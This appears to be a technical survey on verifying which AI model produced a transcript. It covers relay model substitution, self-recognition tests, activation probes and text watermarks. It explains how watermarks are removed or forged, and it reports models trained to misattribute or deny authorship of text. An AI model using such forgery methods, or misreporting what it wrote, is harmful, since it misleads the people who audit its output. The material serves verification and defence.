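None of these is a random sample, so they don't show how common substitution is across the market. A flag also doesn't prove which model was running. At two of the relays Zhang and colleagues tested, LLMmap matched the model labeled "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest, which seems very unlikely for a model that small. GLM-4-9B may just have been the closest match in LLMmap's database.

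Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap identity check at all three relays, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the real model with reduced reasoning. If so, logs from these relays would name the correct model but misstate its configuration.

Wu and colleagues asked each relay 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, five times each. They chose questions that the advertised model usually got right and cheaper models often missed. They flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

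Two relays may also have added hidden instructions. For the same question, the official API reported 36 input tokens and both relays reported 4,416. A long system prompt added by the relays would explain the difference, but so would inflated token counts. If the relays did add a prompt, an evaluator's log would be missing part of the model's context.

In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 relay–model pairs gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes were probably noise near the threshold. But one relay's "GPT-6 Astra" went from matching the official API to scoring 25 points below it. It sometimes answered that the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet taken place, but got the same questions right on other attempts, which is consistent with the relay sending only some requests to an older model.

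### Testing before, during and after an evaluation

An evaluator can make a log more credible by probing the service before, during and after the evaluation. The probes should use the same account, model name and settings as the evaluation, since a relay could route requests by any of these. They should also look like ordinary requests and be mixed randomly among the test items. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the probes daily or every few thousand requests and saving the raw responses. The evaluator should query the official API at the same times, so that a change there isn't mistaken for a change at the relay.

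A pass is stronger evidence against some kinds of substitution than others. In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues with three honest endpoints and three complete substitutions, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and wrongly accepted 5% of substitutions, so a pass was about 19 times as likely from an honest endpoint as from a substituted one. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of substitutions, and its ratio was about 5. These ratios would not apply to a weaker model that someone had fine-tuned to pass.

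Occasional substitution is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test flagged only 4% of the simulations. It flagged none of the simulations with only official answers, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1.04, meaning that a pass is almost as likely with this substitution as without it. A log of 1,000 answers could pass even if 250 came from Luna. Miao and colleagues and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) both provide methods for estimating the share of diverted requests, but a relay that recognizes the probes can make that share look smaller than it is.

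Providers sometimes change a model or its setup without announcing it. These silent updates make a probe weaker evidence of which model produced the rest of the log. *Log Probability Tracking* reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When the researchers asked two of the providers about suspected changes, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a published evaluation may not be the one users later get.

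Suppose an evaluator's probes pass on Monday and Tuesday and fail on Thursday. If the official API still matches its own earlier answers, the relay probably changed something, and the evaluator should at least rerun every item collected since Tuesday's pass. If the official API changed too, the developer may have updated the model, and the log may contain answers from two versions under one name. Without probes from that week, nobody could tell these cases apart later. A failed test months afterwards might only reflect an update, and a pass would show only that the service matched the reference at the time of the test.

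Even complete probe records help only readers who trust the evaluator. Other readers would need evidence from someone else, such as a provider's signature or hardware attestation.

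## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

A checker who can query the named model could also paste in the disputed text and ask whether the model wrote it. The model keeps nothing between conversations, so its answer is based only on the text it is shown. In most published tests, these answers are only slightly more accurate than guessing. Measurements of a model's internal state can distinguish its own text from other text much better than its answers do, but researchers have tested this against only a few alternative sources.

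### Three versions of the question

Researchers call a model's ability to identify its own writing self-recognition, and they test it in three ways. In a pair test, the model receives two texts and must pick the one it wrote. In a yes-or-no test, it receives one text and answers whether it is the author. In a list test, it receives one text and chooses the author from a list of models.

The scores aren't comparable, partly because the score from guessing differs between tests. Suppose ten models write 100 texts each, and we test one that can't recognize its own writing. It will score about 50% on pairs and 10% on the list by guessing. On the yes-or-no test, it can score 90% by always answering no, because it wrote only one text in ten. If half of the texts were its own, the same strategy would score 50%.

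The tests also give the model different information. In a pair test, one of the texts is always the model's own, and the model can compare the two. Someone checking a disputed transcript has no such guarantee, so the yes-or-no test is closest to their situation. A model that writes better than its rival can also succeed at a pair test by always picking the better text, without recognizing its own writing.

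### The early disagreement

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. When shown pairs of summaries, GPT-4 distinguished its own from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. Scores were lower when the models saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it tended to deny writing any summary, including its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite tendency.

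Panickssery and colleagues wanted to explain self-preference, which is a model's habit of rating its own text above other text of equal quality. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it. They took this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove it. Across both recognition and preference questions, swapping the order of the two summaries being compared reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

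Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, concluded instead that models pick whichever answer they judge best, whoever wrote it. They asked ten models to write "security questions", like the ones a bank uses, whose answers would let a model recognize itself. All ten models answered the questions, and each then tried to pick out its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern was much the same when the researchers simply asked the models which answer they preferred.

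Some models did score above 90% on particular questions. Their answers to those questions often had a distinctive opening, refusal or format, which an external classifier could also have used.

### How much of it is quality

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models to find out why earlier studies disagreed. They measured model quality with ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In pair tests, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the tested model's rating exceeded the other author's, and accuracy fell below chance when the other author was stronger.

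The researchers then estimated how well each model would do against an author with the same rating, which should remove most of the benefit of picking the better text. The scores for single texts are balanced accuracies, so a model that always answers no scores 50%.

| Model tested | Choosing from a pair | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
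| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 56.0% | 49.9% |
| Average of all models | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Both sides in the earlier dispute were therefore partly right. Quality explains much of the apparent self-recognition, but most models still beat chance slightly when quality is equal. A good score on pairs is also weak evidence of how well a model will judge a single text, since Qwen had the best pair score and was close to guessing on single texts. When the researchers placed a single text in the model's own earlier turn, as in a transcript, the models averaged only 51.6%, and every model was within five points of chance.

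### Ten models judging a thousand texts

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, ran a yes-or-no test and a list test on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged all 2,000 texts from the ten models.

A model that always answered no would score 90% on the yes-or-no test of whether it wrote a text. The models tested averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, and none scored above 90%. The accuracy of GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen came from answering no almost every time.

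The lowest score, 11.4% on the long texts, evidently belongs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that mostly answered yes to them. Even if Gemini correctly claimed all 100 of its own texts, a score of 11.4% means it also claimed 886 of the other 900. A yes from Gemini was therefore at most 1.02 times as likely for its own text as for someone else's, so it is practically worthless as evidence.

On the list test, overall accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, compared with 10% for random guessing. (The paper reports 10.3% and 10.9% but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which length.) GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts, but 94.0% of the guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones named a GPT or Claude model. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. Telling the models the ten candidates in advance barely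 helped in either test.

Some models show their reasoning, which gives clues to their mistakes. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards answering no on the grounds that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. In another it dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of an unreleased model. It also attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because of a "not merely X but Y" construction, although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. The reasoning often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini.

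Models may also not know their own names. *CAPTA* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind AI agents, reports that only 20 of 250 responses named the exact model correctly when models were asked directly. This could explain some failures on the list test, but probably not most failures on the yes-or-no test, which doesn't require a name. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, all except GLM-4.5 consistently gave the right family. GLM-4.5 said it was Claude half the time. The researchers also note that developers may have trained commercial models not to recognize their own text.

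### Recognizing other models

The best models that Desai and colleagues tested reliably recognized texts from the three largest labs, so the near-chance list results from 2025 no longer apply to the strongest models. But a model can recognize a lab's style without any special knowledge of its own text.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 anonymous analyses of political statements and asked which of four models, including itself, had written each one. Without examples, it named the right author 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It recognized 79.1% of its own texts but 96.9% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dietrich suggests that self-recognition may explain part of Claude's success, but Claude doesn't seem to have much of an advantage on its own text, since it identified Gemini's more reliably.

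With 40 labeled examples, Sonnet's accuracy rose to 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the four models that wrote the texts, was near chance without examples and reached only 38.7% with them. The published figures imply that without examples, Sonnet wrongly attributed about 9% of the other models' texts to itself. It was therefore about 8.5 times as likely to answer "Claude" for a Claude text as for a text by one of the other three. That is fairly good evidence, but the ratio would probably be far lower if the text could plausibly have come from a model that writes like Claude, such as Kimi K3.

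A checker who uses the named model this way is running a style test with that model as the classifier. Another strong model might do just as well, and asking both would be worthwhile.

### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for self-recognition without asking the models anything. They had five open chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured each model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) as it read. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

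The effect seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without post-training had nearly the same entropy on all the answers. The effect also grows with model size. The gap between a model's own text and other text was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token in models with about 70 billion.

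Part of the explanation is that the network tracks how surprising each incoming token is, given its own predictions. A model's own text contains few surprises, and after a run of unsurprising tokens, its next-token predictions become more confident. When the researchers artificially increased the internal signal for surprise, the entropy of those predictions rose.

A model can have this signal and still answer badly. Suppose its entropy averages 0.5 nats per token on its own text and 0.7 on other text. Someone who records its probabilities at every position can calculate the average entropy over several hundred tokens and see the difference. But the model's training may never have rewarded it for using its earlier uncertainty to answer "Did you write this?" Its answer can instead depend on other habits, such as denying authorship when in doubt or associating polished prose with GPT.

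G. and Lindsey found a similar separation in a related task, where Llama 3.1 70B had to report whether someone had prefilled its answer. The model based its report on comparing the answer with a topic it had settled on while reading the question, and did not use its internal signal for surprise. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that self-recognition could rely on a similar comparison with earlier intentions.

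Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, measured the gap between what a network contains and what it answers. Three models with about 8 billion parameters averaged between 39% and 49% on yes-or-no questions, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then worked from the activations at the last token:

1. Collect activations for a sample of the model's own texts and for a sample from another source.
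2. For each sample, find the few directions that account for most of its activations.
3. For a new text, measure how much of its activation lies along each set of directions, and choose the source with the larger amount.

With this method, average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. All three networks contained the information, but their answers did not reflect it.

### What "you" refers to

A model's answer may also depend on which character it is playing. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. For its own summaries, the model put the probability at 0.85 to 0.88 on average, and it rarely claimed summaries written by people. But it gave about the same probability for summaries written by the version of Llama without post-training.

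In the study, the same model then wrote summaries in personas set by a system prompt. Back in its ordinary assistant role, its probability of claiming authorship was 0.89 for the summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. A denial from the ordinary assistant is therefore very weak evidence of forgery if the transcript's system prompt gave the model an unusual voice.

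Giving the judging model a persona also changes its answers. With a pirate persona, it identified summaries written under a dragon persona as its own with probability 0.97, compared with 0.30 when the personas were swapped.

The word "you" can also refer to a position in the conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared how 25 open models represented identical texts placed in an assistant, user or system message. Thirteen models represented the assistant version differently from the other two, a difference the researchers call a self-index. When asked who wrote the assistant message, seven of these 13 models identified it as their own, and none of the other 12 did.

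The self-index appears to cause the models' answers. When the researchers replaced a small part of the internal state for an assistant message with the corresponding part for a user message, all six models tested mostly stopped saying they had written the text. The reverse edit made them say more often that they had written user messages, though the size of this effect varied widely.

But the researchers had supplied the texts themselves, so a model that answered "you" was wrong about who had generated the words, even though it had identified the message's label correctly. Someone who types a false confession into the assistant's turn could get the same answer. The result can also depend on invisible formatting. Qwen3.8-27B normally gave a probability of 0.79 to having written the assistant messages, but only 0.10 when the researchers left out an empty reasoning block that its chat template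 adds to them.

### What a yes or no is worth

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best estimated score on single texts in the tests by St. Amand and colleagues, at 61.5%. If it erred equally often on its own texts and on others, a "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A "yes" would then raise a 50% probability that Opus wrote a text to 61.5%, and a "no" would lower it to 38.5%. For the average model, the ratio would be about 1.2. Current models may do better, but a checker would have to measure that for the specific model and type of text.

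Training can also change a model's answers. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own, and the effect carried over to forms of the question that weren't in the training. A developer could train a model to deny writing an embarrassing text, or could change its answers by accident in an update.

Factors outside the text can also influence the answer. In one of G.'s experiments, changing Llama's activations only on the tokens before a summary raised its average probability of claiming to have written human-written summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Editing activations is a much stronger intervention than rewording a question, but the result is a good reason to keep the question's wording fixed.

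A checker who still wants to ask can run the test like a police lineup, mixing the disputed text with fresh answers to the same prompt from the named model and from plausible substitutes. The checker asks about each text in a new conversation, using the same wording. If the model outputs yes for 80% of its own answers and 75% of the likeliest substitute's, a yes for the disputed text favors the named model over that substitute by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. Asking about the disputed text 50 times would give a more precise yes rate, but it wouldn't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence.

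### Whether internal measurements could do better

For open models, measuring internal activations looks more promising than asking the model. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, averaged over each text, to distinguish the model's summaries of BBC articles from human ones. They compared it with a score based on how improbable the text was, on average, under the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, both methods had an AUC of at least 0.99 when the checker had the original prompt. Without the prompt, the classifier still reached 0.99, but the probability-based score fell to 0.48, about the same as guessing. Activations could therefore help when a transcript is missing the context needed for a replay.

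The main weakness of this result is that people wrote all the other summaries. The classifier may have learned to recognize AI writing in general, in which case it would also accept another model's text as Llama's. Zhou and colleagues tested models against each other, with accuracy ranging from about 60% to 95% depending on the pair. Their method also needs sample texts from the alternative source, so it has the same difficulty with unlisted sources as an ordinary style classifier.

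The entropy signal is further from practical use. G. and Lindsey report averages over 20 prompts rather than error rates for single texts, so a checker can't convert a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats into a likelihood ratio. Models also have very low entropy on famous passages they have memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, so low entropy by itself doesn't show that a model wrote a text.

All of these measurements require the model's weights, and the accuracies reported here come from open models. A checker who also has the exact context and a trustworthy seed can get stronger evidence by replaying the generation with Token-DiFR, so activations are mainly useful when the context or seed is missing.

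## Watermarks in generated text

To watermark text, a provider uses a secret key to put a statistical pattern into the model's word choices. Anyone who has the key can later test a text for that pattern without its prompt, its random seed or the model's weights. Most current Claude models mark their text this way, as do some Google and OpenAI products. Finding the mark in a long passage of prose can be good evidence that one of the provider's models chose many of the words. It does little to show which version did so, what prompt the model received, or whether anyone has edited the record since.

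### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step of generation, the software does the following:

1. It combines the key with the last few tokens to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to color a fixed share γ of the vocabulary green. The rest is red.
3. It adds a constant to the logit of every green token.
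4. It samples the next token as usual.

Green tokens become more likely, but red ones remain possible. The detector doesn't need the model. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, it recomputes the green list at every position, counts the green tokens, and calculates a z-score:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number. In text written without the key, the fraction of green tokens should be about γ, and z is how many standard deviations g is above the expected count, γT.

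Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 4.9. Fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked passages would have this many green tokens by chance.

If someone replaces a block of 20 tokens with unmarked text, the other 180 are still 40% green, which gives 72 green tokens, and the new ones add about 5. The expected count falls to about 77 and z to about 4.4. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a z threshold of about 2.3, so the altered passage still passes easily.

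Scattered edits weaken the watermark more, because each token also helps determine the green lists for the tokens after it. If each list depends on one preceding token, 20 scattered replacements affect up to 40 positions and z falls to about 3.9. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, the same replacements affect up to 100 positions and z falls to about 2.4, which barely passes.

### Watermarks that change only the random choice

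A second family of watermarks replaces the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from the key and the preceding tokens. Unlike boosting green tokens, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Scott Aaronson proposed such a watermark in 2022, using the same Gumbel-Max sampling that Token-DiFR replays. Each candidate token gets a number u between 0 and 1, and a higher u makes the software more likely to pick it. The detector adds up −log(1 − u) over the text, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

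Google DeepMind published another member of this family, SynthID-Text, in 2024. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of it. Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes the algorithm, which picks each token by a tournament. The key and the preceding tokens determine a row of bits for every possible next token, with one bit per round. The software draws a pool of candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a candidate whose bit is 1 beats one whose bit is 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the bits for every token in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

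In an invented example with one round, a model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". The software draws two candidates. If the bit for "overcast" is 1 and the bit for "grey" is 0, the software chooses "overcast" unless both draws were "grey", so the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. After other preceding words the bits may be reversed, so over many contexts each word still appears half the time. But the chosen word has a bit of 1 in 62.5% of cases. Over 200 such choices, that gives about 125 ones instead of the 100 expected by chance, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations.

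This only works when the model has a real choice. If the two draws are different tokens, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so its chance of having a 1 is 3/4. If they are the same token, the chance is 1/2. The expected share of ones is therefore

1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. For two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the share is only 54.5%, and the detector would need about 1,540 choices instead of 200 to get the same 3.5 standard deviations. If one token has all the probability, there is no signal at all. More rounds make the mark stronger, but they can't create choices that the model didn't have.

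SynthID-Text also skips the watermark when a context has already occurred in the same response, since reusing the same bits would make the output repetitive. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, combines ideas from green lists and Aaronson's method. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes its "entropy budget", which balances the watermark's strength against the output's randomness.

### Why short texts and code are hard to test

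*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 500 questions, and the detection threshold was set so that 1% of unmarked answers passed as marked. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports textGrain's performance at the same target false positive rate. The last two columns below give likelihood ratios calculated from these results. They compare marked output with unmarked text and assume that the false positive rate really is 1%.

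| Text | Marked texts detected | Ratio if the detector finds a mark | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens of prose | 39% | 39 | 0.62 |
| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens of prose | 56–59% | 56–59 | 0.41–0.44 |
| textGrain, 200 tokens | about 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a checker initially thought a 200-token passage was equally likely to be marked or unmarked, finding a SynthID-Text mark would raise the probability that it was marked from 50% to 97.5%, while finding none would lower it only to 38%.

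The SynthID-Text detector did little better than guessing on code, with an AUC of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries a weaker watermark than other text, because the watermark doesn't affect places where only one token would be correct, although it can affect comments. Agent logs, which are mostly commands and short remarks, probably have the same problem.

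Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. On 1,000-token passages, Dao, Wu and colleagues' *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) detected 97.8% of SynthID-Text marks with a simple detector that averages the bits, and 99.9% of textGrain marks with their own reconstruction of OpenAI's method. A checker can reach that length by combining the model's turns in a conversation. Unlike style scores, watermark scores from the same conversation can mostly be added up, because the key assigns bits at random in unmarked text, whatever the topic. This works as long as the detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

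### The false positive rate of a single key

The guarantees behind most watermarks hold only on average over all the keys a provider might draw, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag 10% of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%.

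The test used 1,000 keys per scheme and up to 10,000 passages from each of 12 text collections, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. On the worst collection, 14.7% of green-list keys had a rate above 1.5%, compared with 4.5% of textGrain keys. Some green-list keys happen to mark common word pairs as green, and those pairs occur in everyone's writing.

SynthID-Text did much worse with its more sophisticated "Bayesian" detector, which Dao and colleagues think is probably the kind in use. No formula gives this detector's false positive rate, so its operator has to choose a threshold by testing on sample texts. With thresholds set on ordinary web pages, all 1,000 keys failed on Python code, and the average key flagged over a third of unmarked programs. At that rate, even a detector that caught every marked program would be at most three times as likely to flag marked code as unmarked code.

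Dao and colleagues didn't have access to the detectors that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run, which may use different thresholds. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published nothing on its detector's false positives or false negatives.

For schemes with a formula, a stricter threshold solves the problem. A reliable 1% false positive rate requires a threshold with an average rate of 0.0025% across keys, which is 0.5% of 0.5%. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a rate above 0.5%, because any more would push the average too high. The chance of drawing one of those keys and the chance of a false alarm from any other key add up to no more than 1%. At this threshold, detection of 1,000-token passages fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green-list scheme and from 97.8% to 93.4% for the simple SynthID-Text detector. Detection falls further for shorter passages. The method doesn't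 work for the Bayesian detector, so someone checking a disputed transcript with it should ask for its error rate on similar text, and on code separately.

### What a detection says about a transcript

Detecting a watermark shows that software using a certain key probably chose many of the words. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that Claude's translations carry it too, because Claude chooses every word of them. If someone invented a conversation in Greek and had Claude translate it, the English version would be marked throughout. A short story by Claude in which an AI confesses to a crime would also be marked, and anyone could present its dialogue as a real chat. In both cases, the detector would be right about the wording even though the conversation never took place.

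A watermark therefore supports only one of the four claims in "Model M produced this record", the claim of authorship, and only in the sense of who chose the words. The detector has no access to the hidden system prompt and can't show whether messages are missing. The published version of SynthID-Text also doesn't store a date, a user or a conversation number in the text. Nemecek and colleagues note that other schemes can carry a short message, such as a model version, and that a provider could use separate keys for different customers. Anthropic says its watermark contains no identifying information, but outsiders can't check how the company assigns its keys.

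There is some evidence that several Claude models share keys, in which case a watermark couldn't be used to tell them apart. Desyatirikov had no access to the detector and looked for the watermark by asking models to complete sentences with one of four fruits. Each sentence contained a 40-digit number, and the numbers differed only in their last digit. With this kind of watermark, a model should favor the same fruits for a given number, whichever sentence the number appears in.

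In September 2026, the share of Claude Fable 5.1's answers that named its most frequent fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number in the request, compared with 12 points for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked. By November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as marked. Its variation had risen to 47 points, and its pattern across numbers closely matched Fable's (correlation 0.86). Two newer marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had similar patterns. Shared keys would explain these results. But Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern even after Anthropic listed it as marked, and an unmarked Qwen model varied by 59 points in the same kind of test. Desyatirikov's planned test on Fable was also formally inconclusive, because the model refused 44% of the requests and refused those with some numbers more often than others.

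A checker should give the detector only the model's own turns, because user messages and tool results may also contain marked text, for example when a second model plays the customer in an evaluation. Testing long turns separately also helps. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), green-list detection requires a long enough marked passage somewhere in the text, and one such passage can be enough for a whole record to pass. If a record contains the 200 tokens from the earlier example and 200 forged ones, the expected green count is 130 out of 400 and z is about 3.5.

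If the detector finds no mark, the checker has to know whether the claimed model was marking its output at the time. An unmarked Sonnet 5 transcript from early September 2026 is expected, but a marked one would suggest that a different model wrote the text or that someone later ran it through a model that marks its output. A negative result is even weaker evidence when only some outputs carry a mark. If half of a model's outputs are marked and the detector catches 80% of those, it will find nothing in 60% of genuine texts.

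### Removing a mark and forging one

An attacker can remove a watermark so that it no longer links the text to the model that wrote it, or forge one so that other text appears to come from that model. Forgery is the more serious problem for someone checking a transcript, because a missing watermark was never strong evidence that the text came from elsewhere.

Watermarks are fairly easy to remove. Studies reviewed by Nemecek and colleagues found that paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens them and that translation by another model removes them. A theoretical result also shows that someone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, likewise treat strong watermarking as impossible against an adversary who adapts to it.

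The simplest forgery is a small edit to marked text. Suppose the bicycle shop's model wrote a 200-token refusal with 80 green tokens, and someone changes three of the 200 tokens so that the text promises the refund. The expected z-score falls only from 4.9 to about 4.8. Providers want marks to survive light editing, but such marks also survive a small edit that reverses the meaning. Detecting a mark therefore can't confirm the exact wording of a sentence, which is often what is in dispute.

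A forger can also learn the mark from samples. The key makes the model favor the same tokens each time it meets the same context, so someone who collects enough marked text can estimate which tokens are favored and write new text that uses them. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović et al., 2024) reported average success rates above 80% against several green-list schemes for less than $50. If a forger's texts pass 80% of the time, a detection is at most 1.25 times as likely for genuine output as for a forgery. These results don't measure how hard it is to forge the marks that Claude and ChatGPT now use. Basing each choice on more preceding tokens should make the mark harder to learn, since each context comes up less often, but it also makes the mark easier to destroy with scattered edits.

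The European Commission (2026) study of marking techniques defines reliability to include how hard a mark is to learn and forge. A provider's detection rate on its own genuine output doesn't measure that difficulty.

### Detecting and preventing forged marks

Gloaguen and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for forged watermarks. A forger who learned from samples knows which words the key favors only in contexts that appeared in those samples, so the forged mark tends to be strong after common phrases and weak after rare ones. In genuine output, the mark's strength shouldn't depend on what a forger saw. The tests rely on these gaps in the forger's knowledge, so they aren't designed to catch someone who edits a few words of genuine output and leaves the rest of the real mark in place.

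Another approach is to hide a digital signature in the text. Anyone can check such a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a private key can make one. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) describes a version in which the software generates a block of text, signs it, and encodes the signature in the word choices of the next block. An error-correcting code lets the signature survive some changes to the second block. The detector recovers the signature from the second block and uses it to check the first.

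If the signature method is secure, this scheme guarantees that even someone with the public detection key can't get a new first block accepted. The text must also be unpredictable enough to carry a signature, which rules out most short answers and code. Unlike other watermarks, this one fails the check if a single character of the first block changes. That could be an advantage when the transcript must be exact, but a provider could more simply sign the record itself.

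Song and Shahabi also propose a general definition of what a detector should do. They imagine that the provider logs every prompt and response in a ledger, and that a fixed rule decides which strings in the responses count as the provider's. Looking a text up in the ledger would then always give the right answer. They call a watermark "faithful" if its detector gives the same answer as this lookup, except with negligible probability. A false positive is a text the detector accepts even though it isn't close to any string the rule attributes to the provider, and a false negative is one it rejects even though it is close to such a string.

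Faithfulness is a stricter standard than usual because it must hold even against people who have queried both the model and the detector many times. The guarantee in most watermarking papers is only that text written independently of the key won't be flagged, and text from a forger who has queried the model isn't independent of the key.

The rule also has to exclude some genuine output. If a user tells a model to copy a page of *The Hobbit*, that page will be in the ledger, but the provider has no good claim to it. Song and Shahabi therefore require that no text chosen in advance can count as the provider's. A confession that a user dictated to the model shouldn't count either.

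So far, they have shown faithfulness to be achievable only for a toy model in which every output bit is a fair coin flip. Real language is more predictable, so the watermarking software sometimes has to output a bit that doesn't match its code. In a hypothetical example, the code tolerates 20 wrong bits in 100. The designers set aside 15 for these mismatches and promise to recognize text with up to 5 later edits. But if a user asks the model for random bits, there are no mismatches, and the output will still pass after 12 edits. Under the ledger rule, this text is no longer the provider's, so the detection is a false positive.

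Even a perfectly faithful watermark would leave much of a transcript unchecked. The lookup shows only that a string appeared in some response, not which prompt came before it or what the model wrote next. A checker could find both in a real ledger, but Song and Shahabi list good reasons for providers not to keep one, including users' privacy and contractual promises not to store data.

### Who marks text and who can check it

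As of early December 2026, the main deployments are as follows:

| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 listed Claude models, worldwide, in the apps and the API | Approved organizations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; API output worldwide if the customer opts in | Access starts with researchers |
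| Google | Output of Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for the deployed system as of September |

The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Organizations that can apply for the preview include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if the caller changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0, which removes the random choices this kind of watermark relies on, so unmarked logs from these models would not be surprising.

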